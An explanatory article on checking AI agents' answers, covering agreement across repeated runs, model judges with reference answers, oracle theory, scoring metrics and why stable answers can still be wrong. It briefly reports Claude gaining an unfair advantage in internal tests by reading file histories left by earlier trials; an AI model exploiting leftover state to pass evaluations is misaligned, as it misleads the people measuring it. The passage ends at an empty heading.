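# Checking Whether an AI Agent's Answers Are Correct: Model Judges, Expected Answers and the Limits of Consistency

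## Agents, expected answers and judges: the background

An AI agent is a language model that takes several steps, often with tools such as search, before it gives an answer. Companies use agents to answer customers, look up information and write software, and anyone who deploys one needs to find out how often its answers are correct. One common test is to run the agent several times on the same question and see whether the answers agree. Another is to compare the agent's answer with one the tester has independent reason to trust, usually with a second language model making the comparison.

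An agent can give the same wrong answer every time. Suppose an electronics shop uses an agent for customer support, and a customer asks how long they have to return a pair of opened headphones. The shop's general rule allows 30 days, but a separate rule for opened electronics allows only 14. The agent searches the help pages, finds the general rule and answers 30 days. A tester asks the same question nine more times, and each time the agent finds the same page and gives the same answer. Because all ten answers agree, the answer looks safe, but a customer who relies on it and tries to return the headphones on day 20 will be refused. The mistake is found only when someone compares the answer with the rule for opened electronics.

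A *run* is one complete attempt by the agent at one question, started afresh. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, calls this a "trial" and requires each one to start fresh. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the history of file changes from earlier trials. If an agent can read what earlier runs left behind, its answers may agree for that reason alone.

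An *agreement check* tests whether repeated runs give the same answer. It usually produces an agreement score, the share of runs that give the most common answer. A *correctness check* tests whether an answer is right by comparing it with a source other than the agent's own repeated answers. For the headphones, that source is the shop's written rule, and "14 days" is the *expected answer*, which many authors call the reference. A *judge* is a language model the tester asks to decide whether an answer is correct.

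An answer can be stable or unstable, and right or wrong, in any combination. The table shows the four cases for the headphones question, counting the most common answer as the agent's answer.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | 14 days on all ten runs | 30 days on all ten runs |
| **Unstable** | 14 days on six runs, 30 days on four | 30 days on six runs, 14 days on four |

An agreement check separates the top row from the bottom row, but it takes a correctness check to separate the left column from the right. The shop's agent is in the top right cell because it makes what researchers call a self-consistent error, which is a wrong answer that the model gives with the same meaning on every run.

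*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) found that, in one clinical setting, models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more of a set of mistakes that physicians had confirmed as genuine. The study had ten models produce something with a stated property, then asked each model whether its own output had that property. For instance, a model might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right option, and then have to solve it. The study measured consistency between producing and evaluating, not between repeated runs, and ten models is a small sample. The result does not show that stable answers are worse, but it is evidence against using consistency as a substitute for correctness.

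### The oracle problem

Software testers faced this difficulty decades before language models. Every test of a program needs a source for the correct output, which testers call an *oracle*. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to William Howden's 1978 work. An oracle may be a written specification, an earlier version of the program, or a person who knows what the program should do. The oracle problem is that for many programs and inputs, a reliable oracle is difficult or impossible to get.

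*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses a function that reports whether a year is a leap year to show why a program's output can be hard to check. Given 1900, the function returns "false". This is correct, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, but a tester who doesn't know that rule can't tell. Testers of most real programs have the same difficulty, because nobody knows the right output in advance and working it out by hand takes too much effort. Elaine Weyuker (1982) called such programs "non-testable" and described a partial solution, the pseudo-oracle, which is a separately written program that takes the same input so that a tester can investigate wherever the two outputs differ.

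Another partial remedy compares related runs of a single program. Mughal and Bilal give the example of running the leap-year function twice on the same year and requiring the same result. This is an agreement check applied to ordinary software, and like other agreement checks it misses errors that repeat, such as a faulty function returning "true" for 1900 on both runs.

Barr and colleagues describe the possible failures of an oracle formally. Let *G* be an ideal oracle that always gives the right verdict, and *D* the oracle that the tester has. For a behaviour *a*, *D* is sound if *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*, meaning that everything it accepts is correct. It is complete if *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*, meaning that it accepts everything that is correct. Practical oracles cannot in general be both, and outside trivial cases nobody has access to *G*. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) applies this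 to agents. An incorrect oracle can reject valid behaviour or miss a defect, so checking the oracle becomes part of the testing.

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, call the problem "especially acute" for agents because one query can have many acceptable answers, and what is acceptable may depend on whether a product manager or a technical lead is asking. Language models also generate text partly at random, so an unchanged agent can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. In addition, agents take many steps, often more than 40 when they fix a reported fault in a software project. A misreading at the first step can affect all the later ones and show up only at the end, in an answer that may look orderly.

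### From string matching to model judges

Even with an expected answer, a person or program has to compare it with what the agent wrote. The older method was string matching, in which a program tests whether the two texts are the same, usually after removing capitals, punctuation and articles. According to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), this is enough when a question has exactly one correct answer, counting each wording as a separate answer. The headphones question has many, including "14 days", "two weeks" and "you have a fortnight to bring them back", and no tester can list them all.

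Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared string matching with human grading. They collected answers from 12 systems to 301 factual questions from a popular benchmark and had people regrade them. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 12.6% under exact match and 71.4% under human grading. One question asked for a former name of Beijing. The benchmark listed "Peking", so string matching rejected "Jicheng", which is also correct. More than half of the correct answers that string matching missed just reworded the expected answer. Under human grading, the system that ranked first by exact match fell behind a version of InstructGPT that was given worked examples.

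Graders can also wrongly reject numerical answers. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests reproducing the results of scientific papers. A researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Anthropic reports that the model scored 95% after the faults were fixed and it was run with less restrictive software around it. It is unclear how much of the rise came from fixing the grader alone.

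People can grade free text well but slowly, which made language models attractive as graders. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its common name and its first systematic study. They argued that, for open-ended questions, rule-based grading programs were extremely hard to write and older metrics based on word overlap did not work. They described three kinds of judge. The first compares two answers and picks the better one, the second scores a single answer, and the third grades an answer using a reference solution.

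Their best-known result is that GPT-4, the strongest judge they tried, agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But people were choosing which of two chatbot answers they preferred, not checking which was correct. A customer may well prefer a warm and detailed "30 days" to a curt "14 days", and a judge that predicted this preference perfectly would then choose the wrong answer about the headphones.

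Judges that are given a reference answer are the most directly relevant to correctness. Chandak and colleagues distinguish their task sharply from judging without a reference. Given a reference *a*, the judge only has to decide whether *R* means the same as *a* in the context of the question. Without one, it must decide whether *R* belongs to *A*, which requires knowing the answer. For example, a judge given the reference "14 days" can reject "30 days" because the numbers differ. If it had no reference, it would have to guess the shop's rules, and 30 days is a plausible period for returns.

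Mughal and Bilal therefore treat "LLM as a judge" as the name of a mechanism, not as a reason for trust. They would ask what could be cited to defend any given verdict. Of the 83 studies they reviewed on software oracles that involve language models, just over half reached their verdicts without a specification.

### Measuring a judge's mistakes

A judge is itself an oracle that can err, in the two ways already described. A *false pass* is a wrong answer that the judge marks correct. A *false fail* is a correct answer that the judge marks wrong. Suppose the shop's tester prepares 100 questions, and careful human checking finds that the agent got 80 right and 20 wrong. A judge then grades the same answers:

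| | Judge marks correct | Judge marks wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | 76 | 4 (false fails) | 80 |
| **Answer is wrong** | 5 (false passes) | 15 | 20 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the judge marks correct, here 76 of 80, or 95%. *Specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong, here 15 of 20, or 75%. A sound oracle in Barr and colleagues' sense has a specificity of 100%, and a complete one has a sensitivity of 100%. Neither figure is much use alone, since a judge that passes everything has perfect sensitivity and a specificity of zero. The judge in the table passes 81 answers, almost exactly the true number, even though nine of its verdicts are wrong. The five false passes and four false fails nearly cancel in the total, but customers still receive the five wrong answers.

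The judge agrees with the human check on 91 answers out of 100. That sounds better than it is, because a judge that passed everything would agree on 80. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for such agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the two raters kept their overall proportions of "correct" and "wrong" but assigned them to answers at random. The human check marks 80% of answers correct and the judge 81%, so *p*ₑ = 0.80 × 0.81 + 0.20 × 0.19 = 0.686, and κ = (0.91 − 0.686) / (1 − 0.686), or about 0.71. For the judge that passes everything, *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 0.80, so kappa is zero.

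*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with the consensus of ten physicians. The small model Qwen3-4B agreed with the consensus on 78.8% of answers, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.444. Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge, reached 87.8% and a kappa of 0.694. This was close to the result for individual physicians, who averaged 88.3% and 0.709 when each was compared with the consensus of the other nine. The physicians were also some way from unanimous.

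Sensitivity, specificity and kappa all require a yes-or-no verdict. Some methods instead give a degree of suspicion, such as the number of runs out of ten that differ from the most common answer. These methods are usually measured by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the method ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, suppose three wrong answers have 5, 4 and 0 differing runs, and two right answers have 1 and 2. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives six pairs. The wrong answer has more differing runs in four of them, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67 (a tie would count as half). The other two pairs both include the wrong answer with no differing runs, which is like the headphones answer.

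### Test questions and live questions

All of these measures need somebody to know which answers are right. The tester picks *test questions* in advance, and the shop can work through its own rules to write an expected answer for each. *Live questions* come from customers once the agent is in service, and they usually have no expected answer. LangChain's *evaluation concepts*, part of the documentation for a widely used set of tools for building agents, makes the same distinction. Its offline evaluators receive reference outputs along with the agent's run, while its online evaluators receive only the run. Anthropic also lists the lack of a ground truth for grading as one drawback of monitoring an agent in service.

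There are exceptions, such as Anthropic's example of an agent that reports a flight as booked. Checking the database shows whether the reservation exists, and a company can do the same for a live booking. But no one has prepared an answer for a customer who writes that the opened headphones were a gift and a replacement for a faulty pair. An employee could work one out, but if employees did this for every message, there would be no reason to have an agent.

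An agreement check needs no expected answer, so the shop can run it on any live question by running the agent a few more times. This is much of the check's appeal, and it is also why the shop needs to know which errors the check misses. Correctness checks mostly cover live questions indirectly, because the shop measures the agent on test questions and assumes that customers will ask similar ones. To keep the test questions close to what customers ask, Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. Once the customer with the headphones has complained, the shop can add the question to its test set with "14 days" as the expected answer.

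## Running the agent several times and measuring agreement

A tester measuring agreement has to decide how many times to run the agent, how much randomness to allow, what to reset between runs, and when two answers count as the same. Each choice can change the measured agreement even if the agent doesn't change.

### Setting up the runs

Most studies use between three and ten runs per question, few enough that the runs can all agree by chance. An agent that gives a particular answer on 37% of its runs will give that answer three times in a row about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). An answer that comes up on 74% of runs has the same 5% chance of appearing ten times in a row. Even ten identical answers therefore don't rule out that the agent answers differently on about a quarter of its runs.

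Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 reported faults in real software projects. With the typical variation they saw, a tester comparing two versions of an agent needs to run each version through the whole test set about nine times to reliably detect a difference of two percentage points, and 36 times to detect a difference of one point.

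*Temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next piece of text. Runs can differ even at temperature 0, where the model should always take the most likely piece, because of tiny rounding differences that depend on the hardware and on what else the server is processing. At temperature 0, one agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved between 18.2% and 21.4% of the tasks, depending on the pass. In one case, two runs produced the same first 93 pieces of text and then worded the next step slightly differently. They went on to search different places, and only one fixed the fault.

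Lowering the temperature can also raise agreement without making the agent more accurate. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested this on 20 questions with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent followed a single sequence of actions on each question at temperature 0 and an average of 1.7 different sequences per question at 0.7, but its accuracy was 85% at both settings. It therefore makes sense to test with the settings that customers will get. Many newer models do not allow a choice of temperature. For example, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any temperature other than the default.

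Runs can also vary too little. Mehta at first got identical action sequences from Gemini 3 Pro on more than 99% of runs, because the service did not fully apply the temperature until Mehta changed another setting. A tester who missed this would have recorded almost perfect agreement.

Between runs, the tester has to reset everything the agent can change. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the usual formulas for repeated trials hold only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. Answering a question about a return period changes nothing. But if the shop's agent issues a refund in the first run, the order will already be refunded when the second begins, so the tester needs a fresh copy of the order database each time.

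Runs may also share a condition that nobody has noticed. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that this makes a string of successes more likely than if the runs were independent. Suppose the shop's search tool works on half of all days, and the agent is always right on those days and always wrong on the others. Two runs on the same day would both succeed 50% of the time, compared with 25% for independent runs with the same average success rate. Spreading the runs over several days would reveal the problem.

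### Deciding whether two answers mean the same

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found that the final texts of repeated runs matched exactly less than 5% of the time, so a tester who compared the raw text would find disagreement almost everywhere. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes the usual remedy for an agent that searches the web, which is to remove differences in capitals, punctuation and formatting, then group the answers by meaning.

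In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group answers by testing for *entailment*. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other when both are read as replies to the same question. To save work, the program compares each new answer with just one member of each existing group. The researchers used a language model, GPT-3.5, for these comparisons, giving it the question and two answers and asking whether the first entailed the second.

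Each answer has to entail the other because answers often differ by a condition. "You have 30 days" entails "You have 30 days if you keep the receipt", but the second does not entail the first, and the difference matters to a customer who has lost the receipt. The test can be too strict. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The program put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain. Since the grouping depends on a model's judgments, a tester should read some of the groups before trusting the scores.

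### Scoring agreement

With the answers grouped, the agreement score is the share of runs in the largest group. Mehta writes it as

*s* = max over *a* of (1/*k*) Σᵢ **1**[*f*ᵢ = *a*]

where *k* is the number of runs, *f*ᵢ is the answer on run *i*, and **1**[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An agent that answers "14 days" on six runs and "30 days" on four scores 0.6.

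This score ignores how the other answers are spread. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues developed to detect invented answers, takes the spread into account. The tester samples several answers, groups them by meaning and computes

SE = −Σ *p*(*C*) ln *p*(*C*)

where *p*(*C*) is the share of answers in group *C*. The original version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. Many companies do not reveal those probabilities, so the researchers also proposed this simpler version, which only counts answers, and found that it worked about as well. For ten runs on the headphones question, the two scores compare as follows:

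| Answers on ten runs | Agreement score | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days on all ten | 1.0 | 0 |
| 14 days on six, 30 days on four | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 14 days on six, four other answers once each | 0.6 | 1.23 |

Entropy depends on the number of runs. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides it by the logarithm of that number to get a scale from 0 to 1, which turns the last two values into 0.29 and 0.53. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that count-based entropy is usually too low at practical sample sizes. A handful of runs will often miss the rarer answers.

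Farquhar and colleagues tested six models, all small and old by current standards, on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wording. They designed semantic entropy to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, as when a model names the correct target of a cancer drug on one attempt and a different target on the next. They say it does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

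The tester can also compare the steps recorded in each run. The simplest measure is the number of distinct action sequences across the runs. If one run searches, reads a page and answers, while another searches twice before reading and answering, that makes two sequences, even if both end in "14 days". Yagubyan measures how similar two sequences are by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of tools into the other, dividing by the length of the longer one, and subtracting the result from 1. If each step in the example counts as a tool call, the sequences differ by one insertion and the longer has four steps, so their similarity is 0.75.

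### Repeated success

One popular measure of repeated runs looks like an agreement score but is not one. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer service agents, introduced *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), the chance that *k* runs of the same task all succeed. If *c* out of *n* runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. For an agent that gets the headphones question right on six runs out of ten, pass^3 is 20/120, or about 17%. The better-known *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, which for the same agent and three runs is about 97%.

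Calculating pass^k requires knowing which runs succeeded. Yao and colleagues compared the shop or airline database at the end of each run with a correct final state they had prepared in advance. The agent that wrongly answers "30 days" on every run has an agreement score of 1 and a pass^k of zero.

The measure is still useful on test questions, because an average success rate can hide a lot of instability. In *τ-bench*, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in a single run but had only about a 25% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in newer models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task and measured how consistently each one succeeded or failed. Consistency was low for all of them, and smaller models were often at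 least as consistent as larger ones. Calculating their measure also requires knowing which runs succeeded, although an agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score on that task.

### Changing the question

A tester can also alter the question instead of repeating it. A *metamorphic test* changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the method comes from ordinary software testing, where it lets testers check a program without knowing the right output for any single input. In the simplest tests, the output should stay the same. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes a tool that automates such tests, for example by adding random spaces to a question and checking that the answer doesn't change.

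For the headphones, a tester might ask "Can I still send back headphones if I've broken the seal, and until when?" The new wording may lead the agent to the page on opened electronics, and the answer would change to 14 days. The two answers would conflict, revealing an error that the tester had missed by asking the same question ten times. If both wordings lead to the general page, the error will remain undetected.

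Other tests pass only if the answer changes. The shop could ask about unopened headphones and then about opened ones, and require two different periods. This would catch the error, but only a tester who already knew that opening the box matters would think of it.

*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) collects 191 such relations for language models. Its researchers built 36 of them into a tool and ran about 560,000 tests on three models. They warn that a test can raise a false alarm when a paraphrase accidentally shifts the meaning or when two different answers are both acceptable. The program that decides whether two outputs match also becomes part of the oracle, so its mistakes lead to wrong test results.

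Rabanser and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each task and found that some models lost much more accuracy than others when the wording changed. Many models handled simulated technical faults, such as a tool failing to respond, better than rewording.

### How well agreement predicts correctness

Mehta's experiment is the most direct test of whether stable agents are right more often. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, which are now about a year old or older, so the percentages may not carry over to current models. Each agent could search for documents, open one, or give a final answer. The 200 questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from two sources. In this test, those sources were mixed with eight irrelevant paragraphs. Each agent answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7, for 8,000 runs in all.

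Mehta called a question "consistent" for a model if the ten runs followed at most two distinct action sequences, and "inconsistent" if they followed four or more. These labels depend only on the actions taken, so runs on a consistent question could still end in different answers. Accuracy was 82–87% on consistent questions and 41–65% on inconsistent ones, depending on the model. The gap was widest for Gemini (86.5% against 41.2%) and narrowest for Llama (82.3% against 64.7%).

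Part of this gap exists because hard questions produce both more errors and more varied paths. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link stayed moderately strong for Gemini, became weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and disappeared for Claude. This matters less to a tester who just wants to find suspect answers than to someone who thinks stability itself makes an answer right, since nobody knows in advance how hard a live question is for the agent, and disagreement is one way to find out.

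Disagreement between runs detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 for Claude, 0.69 for GPT-5, 0.71 for Llama and 0.78 for Gemini. These figures use whichever measure worked best for each model, so they slightly overstate the method's performance. Disagreement still did better than asking the model how confident it was. On a smaller set of 100 questions with three of the models, disagreement scored 0.65–0.74, while stated confidence scored 0.48–0.55, close to guessing.

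Mehta then tried two ways of putting agreement to use. *Majority voting* takes the most common answer as the final one. Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced it for language models that reason through a problem without tools, and by Mehta's account it raised their accuracy by 5 to 17 points. The alternative is to answer only when all the runs agree and otherwise to abstain. The table gives the accuracy of each method with three runs:

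| Model | Single run | Majority vote | Only when all three agree | Share of questions answered when all must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting added at most 2 points. According to Mehta, this is because an agent that searches for the wrong thing early tends to follow that mistake to the end, so the runs share an error that voting can't remove. Abstaining added 6 to 14 points for three of the models but left roughly 40 to 50% of questions unanswered.

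Gemini gained only 1.2 points from abstaining, even though its action sequences predicted errors better than those of the other three models. For Gemini, the action sequences contained information that agreement between the final answers did not. A measure that works for one model may not work for another, so a tester needs some questions with known answers to check.

Mehta also sorted the 200 questions by the consistency of the path and by whether the majority answer was right:

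| Path and majority answer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, right | 67.5% | 61.5% | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| Consistent, wrong | 10.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 5.5% |
| Inconsistent, right | 10.5% | 7.5% | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Inconsistent, wrong | 5.5% | 7.0% | 19.0% | 14.0% |

The columns do not add up to 100% because some questions produced exactly three sequences. Between 5.5% and 10% of questions got consistently wrong answers, which no amount of filtering by agreement can catch. These made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's. The check was therefore most likely to miss errors made by Claude, the most accurate and stable of the four agents.

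Some of these "wrong" answers were right. Mehta's program ignored capitals and marked an answer correct if it contained the expected answer or the expected answer contained it. It rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the benchmark had "Pasek & Paul". On the 36 hardest questions, models were consistent in 61 cases, and the program marked 52 of those wrong. A person checked the 52 and found that about 30% were correct answers in a different form. The table's figures for consistently wrong answers are therefore probably somewhat too high, though only one person did the checking, and only on the hard questions.

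### Stable tools and stable arguments

Agents answering HotpotQA questions do little besides search. Yagubyan studied agents that also send emails, create calendar events and do calculations. The study used 19 tasks and simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. Six models, all older than the newest model in Mehta's study, attempted each task ten times at temperature 1.0, for 1,140 runs in total.

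Across runs, the agents were more consistent in which tools they called than in the arguments they passed to those tools, such as a search phrase or the text of an email. The average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. When the similarity of tool sequences was 0.90 or higher, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. The similarity of arguments was not significantly correlated with success (correlation 0.12).

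The result for tools is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scoring method itself partly linked stability to success. Yagubyan counted a run as correct only if it called every tool on a list for that task, so a run that skipped a required tool lowered both the stability score and the success rate.

Arguments still matter, although many of the variations were harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. In the electronics shop, the search phrase determines whether the agent finds the general return rule or the one for opened electronics. An agent that searches for "return period" every time will always be wrong, even though its arguments are perfectly stable.

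### Using the results

Agreement is most useful for deciding which answers to check first. An AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78 is far from perfect, but if the shop's staff can review 50 answers a day, they should expect to find more errors among the 50 with the least agreement than among 50 chosen at random. They shouldn't read the agreement score as the probability that an answer is right, because in Mehta's data the two differed by 9 to 17 points on average, depending on the model.

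The shop can also have the agent pass a question to an employee whenever three runs disagree. Suppose it receives 1,000 questions a day and its agent performs as GPT-5 did in Mehta's test. With single runs, customers would get about 204 wrong answers. With the three-run rule, the agent would answer 552 questions and get about 66 of them wrong. Employees would handle the other 448, including about 310 that a single run would have answered correctly. The shop would also pay for three times as many runs. Mehta adds that such a filter may more often reject rare kinds of question or messages in less common languages, so those customers would wait longer for a reply.

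Disagreement can also help developers find and fix unstable behaviour. In Yagubyan's study, arguments varied much more when the request was vague, and 60% of the differences between runs began within the first two steps. If the shop's agent answers "14 days" on six runs and "30 days" on four, a developer can compare the first searches and may find that different phrases led to different help pages. Adding a link from the general page to the rule for opened electronics might then make the answers agree. The developer would still need to check the answers against the rule to make sure they agree on the correct period, 14 days.

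## Why agreement misses errors the agent repeats

Repeated runs show which answer an agent gives most often, but that answer may be wrong. If the runs are independent, then as the tester adds more, the share giving each answer *a* approaches *p*(*a*), the probability that the agent gives that answer to the question. The most common answer is then the one with the highest *p*(*a*), and the agreement score approaches that probability, whether or not the answer is correct.

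### A worked example

Suppose the agent faces 1,000 questions. It always answers 700 of them correctly. On 80 it gives the same wrong answer every time, as it does for the headphones. On the other 220 it is right half the time, and no two runs give the same wrong answer. In a single run, the agent therefore gets 80 + 110 = 190 questions wrong on average, or 19%.

Now the tester accepts an answer only if five runs agree. The 700 correct answers and the 80 repeated errors all pass. An unstable question passes only if all five runs are right, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32, so about 7 of the 220 pass. The tester accepts about 787 answers, and 80 of them (10.2%) are wrong.

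| Runs that must agree | Answers accepted | Wrong answers among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 190 | 19.0% |
| 2 | 835 | 80 | 9.6% |
| 5 | 787 | 80 | 10.2% |
| 10 | 780 | 80 | 10.3% |
| Unlimited | 780 | 80 | 10.3% |

The second run removes all the unstable wrong answers. Every run after that removes only correct ones, which is why the share of wrong answers creeps up. With a real agent, the wrong answers to an unstable question sometimes coincide, so clearing them out takes more than two runs, but the limit is the same. The chance that *k* runs all agree on a question is the sum of *p*(*a*)^*k* over its possible answers, and as *k* grows this shrinks to zero unless one answer has a probability of 1. If the agent is always right on *R* questions and always gives the same wrong answer on *W*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong approaches

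*W* / (*R* + *W*)

which here is 80/780. More runs change neither *R* nor *W*.

Majority voting also gets the same 80 questions wrong. With unlimited runs, the correct answer wins the vote on all 220 unstable questions, because half the runs give it and no wrong answer comes up twice. The agent would then answer every question and get 8% wrong. That error rate is lower than the unanimity rule's here, but more voting can't reduce it further.

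### How often models repeat their mistakes

The size of *W* varies widely between models and between kinds of question. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) defined self-consistent errors in a way that others could measure. They recorded a model's answer at temperature 0, then drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning, which they tested by checking that the answers entailed one another.

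They applied it to nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), using questions on science and general trivia. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. An agreement check therefore misses a larger share of the errors as models grow.

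*Confidently Wrong* (2026) shows a similar pattern among three small models answering questions about financial reports. Qwen3-8B was the most accurate, with 69.9% of its answers correct, yet 19% of its answers were wrong and unanimous across eight repeats. Llama-3.1-8B was the least accurate, at 60.1%, but only 5% of its answers were unanimously wrong. Unanimous wrong answers made up about 63% of Qwen's errors and 13% of Llama's, a contrast similar to that between Claude and Llama in Mehta's test of agents. On a second, easier set of financial questions, 4–7% of each model's answers were unanimously wrong.

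Newer models repeat mistakes too. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions, mostly from professional exams. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or adding irrelevant text, and scored the agreement among the answers from 0 to 1. About 60% of the wrong answers had a score of 0.8 or higher, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Changing the question, as a metamorphic test does, therefore fails to expose many repeated errors.

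A tester who uses agreement to choose between models can end up with the worse one. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), several models repeatedly labeled 30 items from legal documents. Astra gave the same label every time on 28 items, but six of those labels were wrong. Sonnet was consistent on 25 items and wrong on one of them. Thirty items are too few to rank the two models, but the result shows that a more consistent model isn't necessarily more reliable.

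### High agreement on hard questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports the largest experiment on agreement and correctness. It analyses 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course collected from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They drew 50 answers each time they put a question to a model. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and others from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

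Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the rank correlation between the agreement score and whether the majority answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ordering. GPT-4.1 was the most stable model on GPQA, with an average agreement of 0.89. Each entry consists of one student's 50 answers to one question. GPT-4.1's agreement was 0.8 or more on 77% of entries, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had a lower average agreement, 0.82, but was slightly more accurate, at 52% against 48%.

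The 48% figure applies to very hard questions and a model that is now well over a year old. In the formula above, *W* was nearly as large as *R*. When Mehta's agents answered easier questions, about 12% of the unanimous answers from three of the four models were wrong. A shop whose customers mostly ask about opening hours would have an even lower rate, although its agent might do much worse on questions about exceptions to the return rules.

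The student data are also limited because the students wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and did not record which exact version of each model they used or when. Ding therefore repeated part of the experiment with recorded model versions, drawing 20 answers to each of 48 questions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than the mini version's did (0.89 against 0.82), while both models were right on 48% of questions. This confirms that the larger model was more consistent without being more accurate, but the test was too small to show whether agreement predicts correctness less well for that model. Some of the benchmark's official answers may also be wrong. Every model Ding tested answered D to one question for which the official answer is B.

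A smaller check on Anthropic's models, in which each model answered each of 48 questions only ten times, gave a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 had an agreement score of at least 0.8 on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on only 20% of the questions where its agreement score was that high.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to test the kind of model behind the worked example, in which each question has fixed answer probabilities and the runs are independent. For each question, they estimated how likely GPT-4.1 was to give each wrong answer, using only the other students' runs. They then simulated independent runs with those probabilities. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement among wrong answers on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. For five open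 models that they ran themselves under one fixed procedure, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement. Differences between students' runs, such as their prompts, could account for the agreement that the simulation did not reproduce for GPT-4.1. A fixed tendency towards one wrong answer is therefore enough to explain most of the misleading agreement, but the simulation does not show where that tendency comes from.

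### Why detectors do worse than guessing

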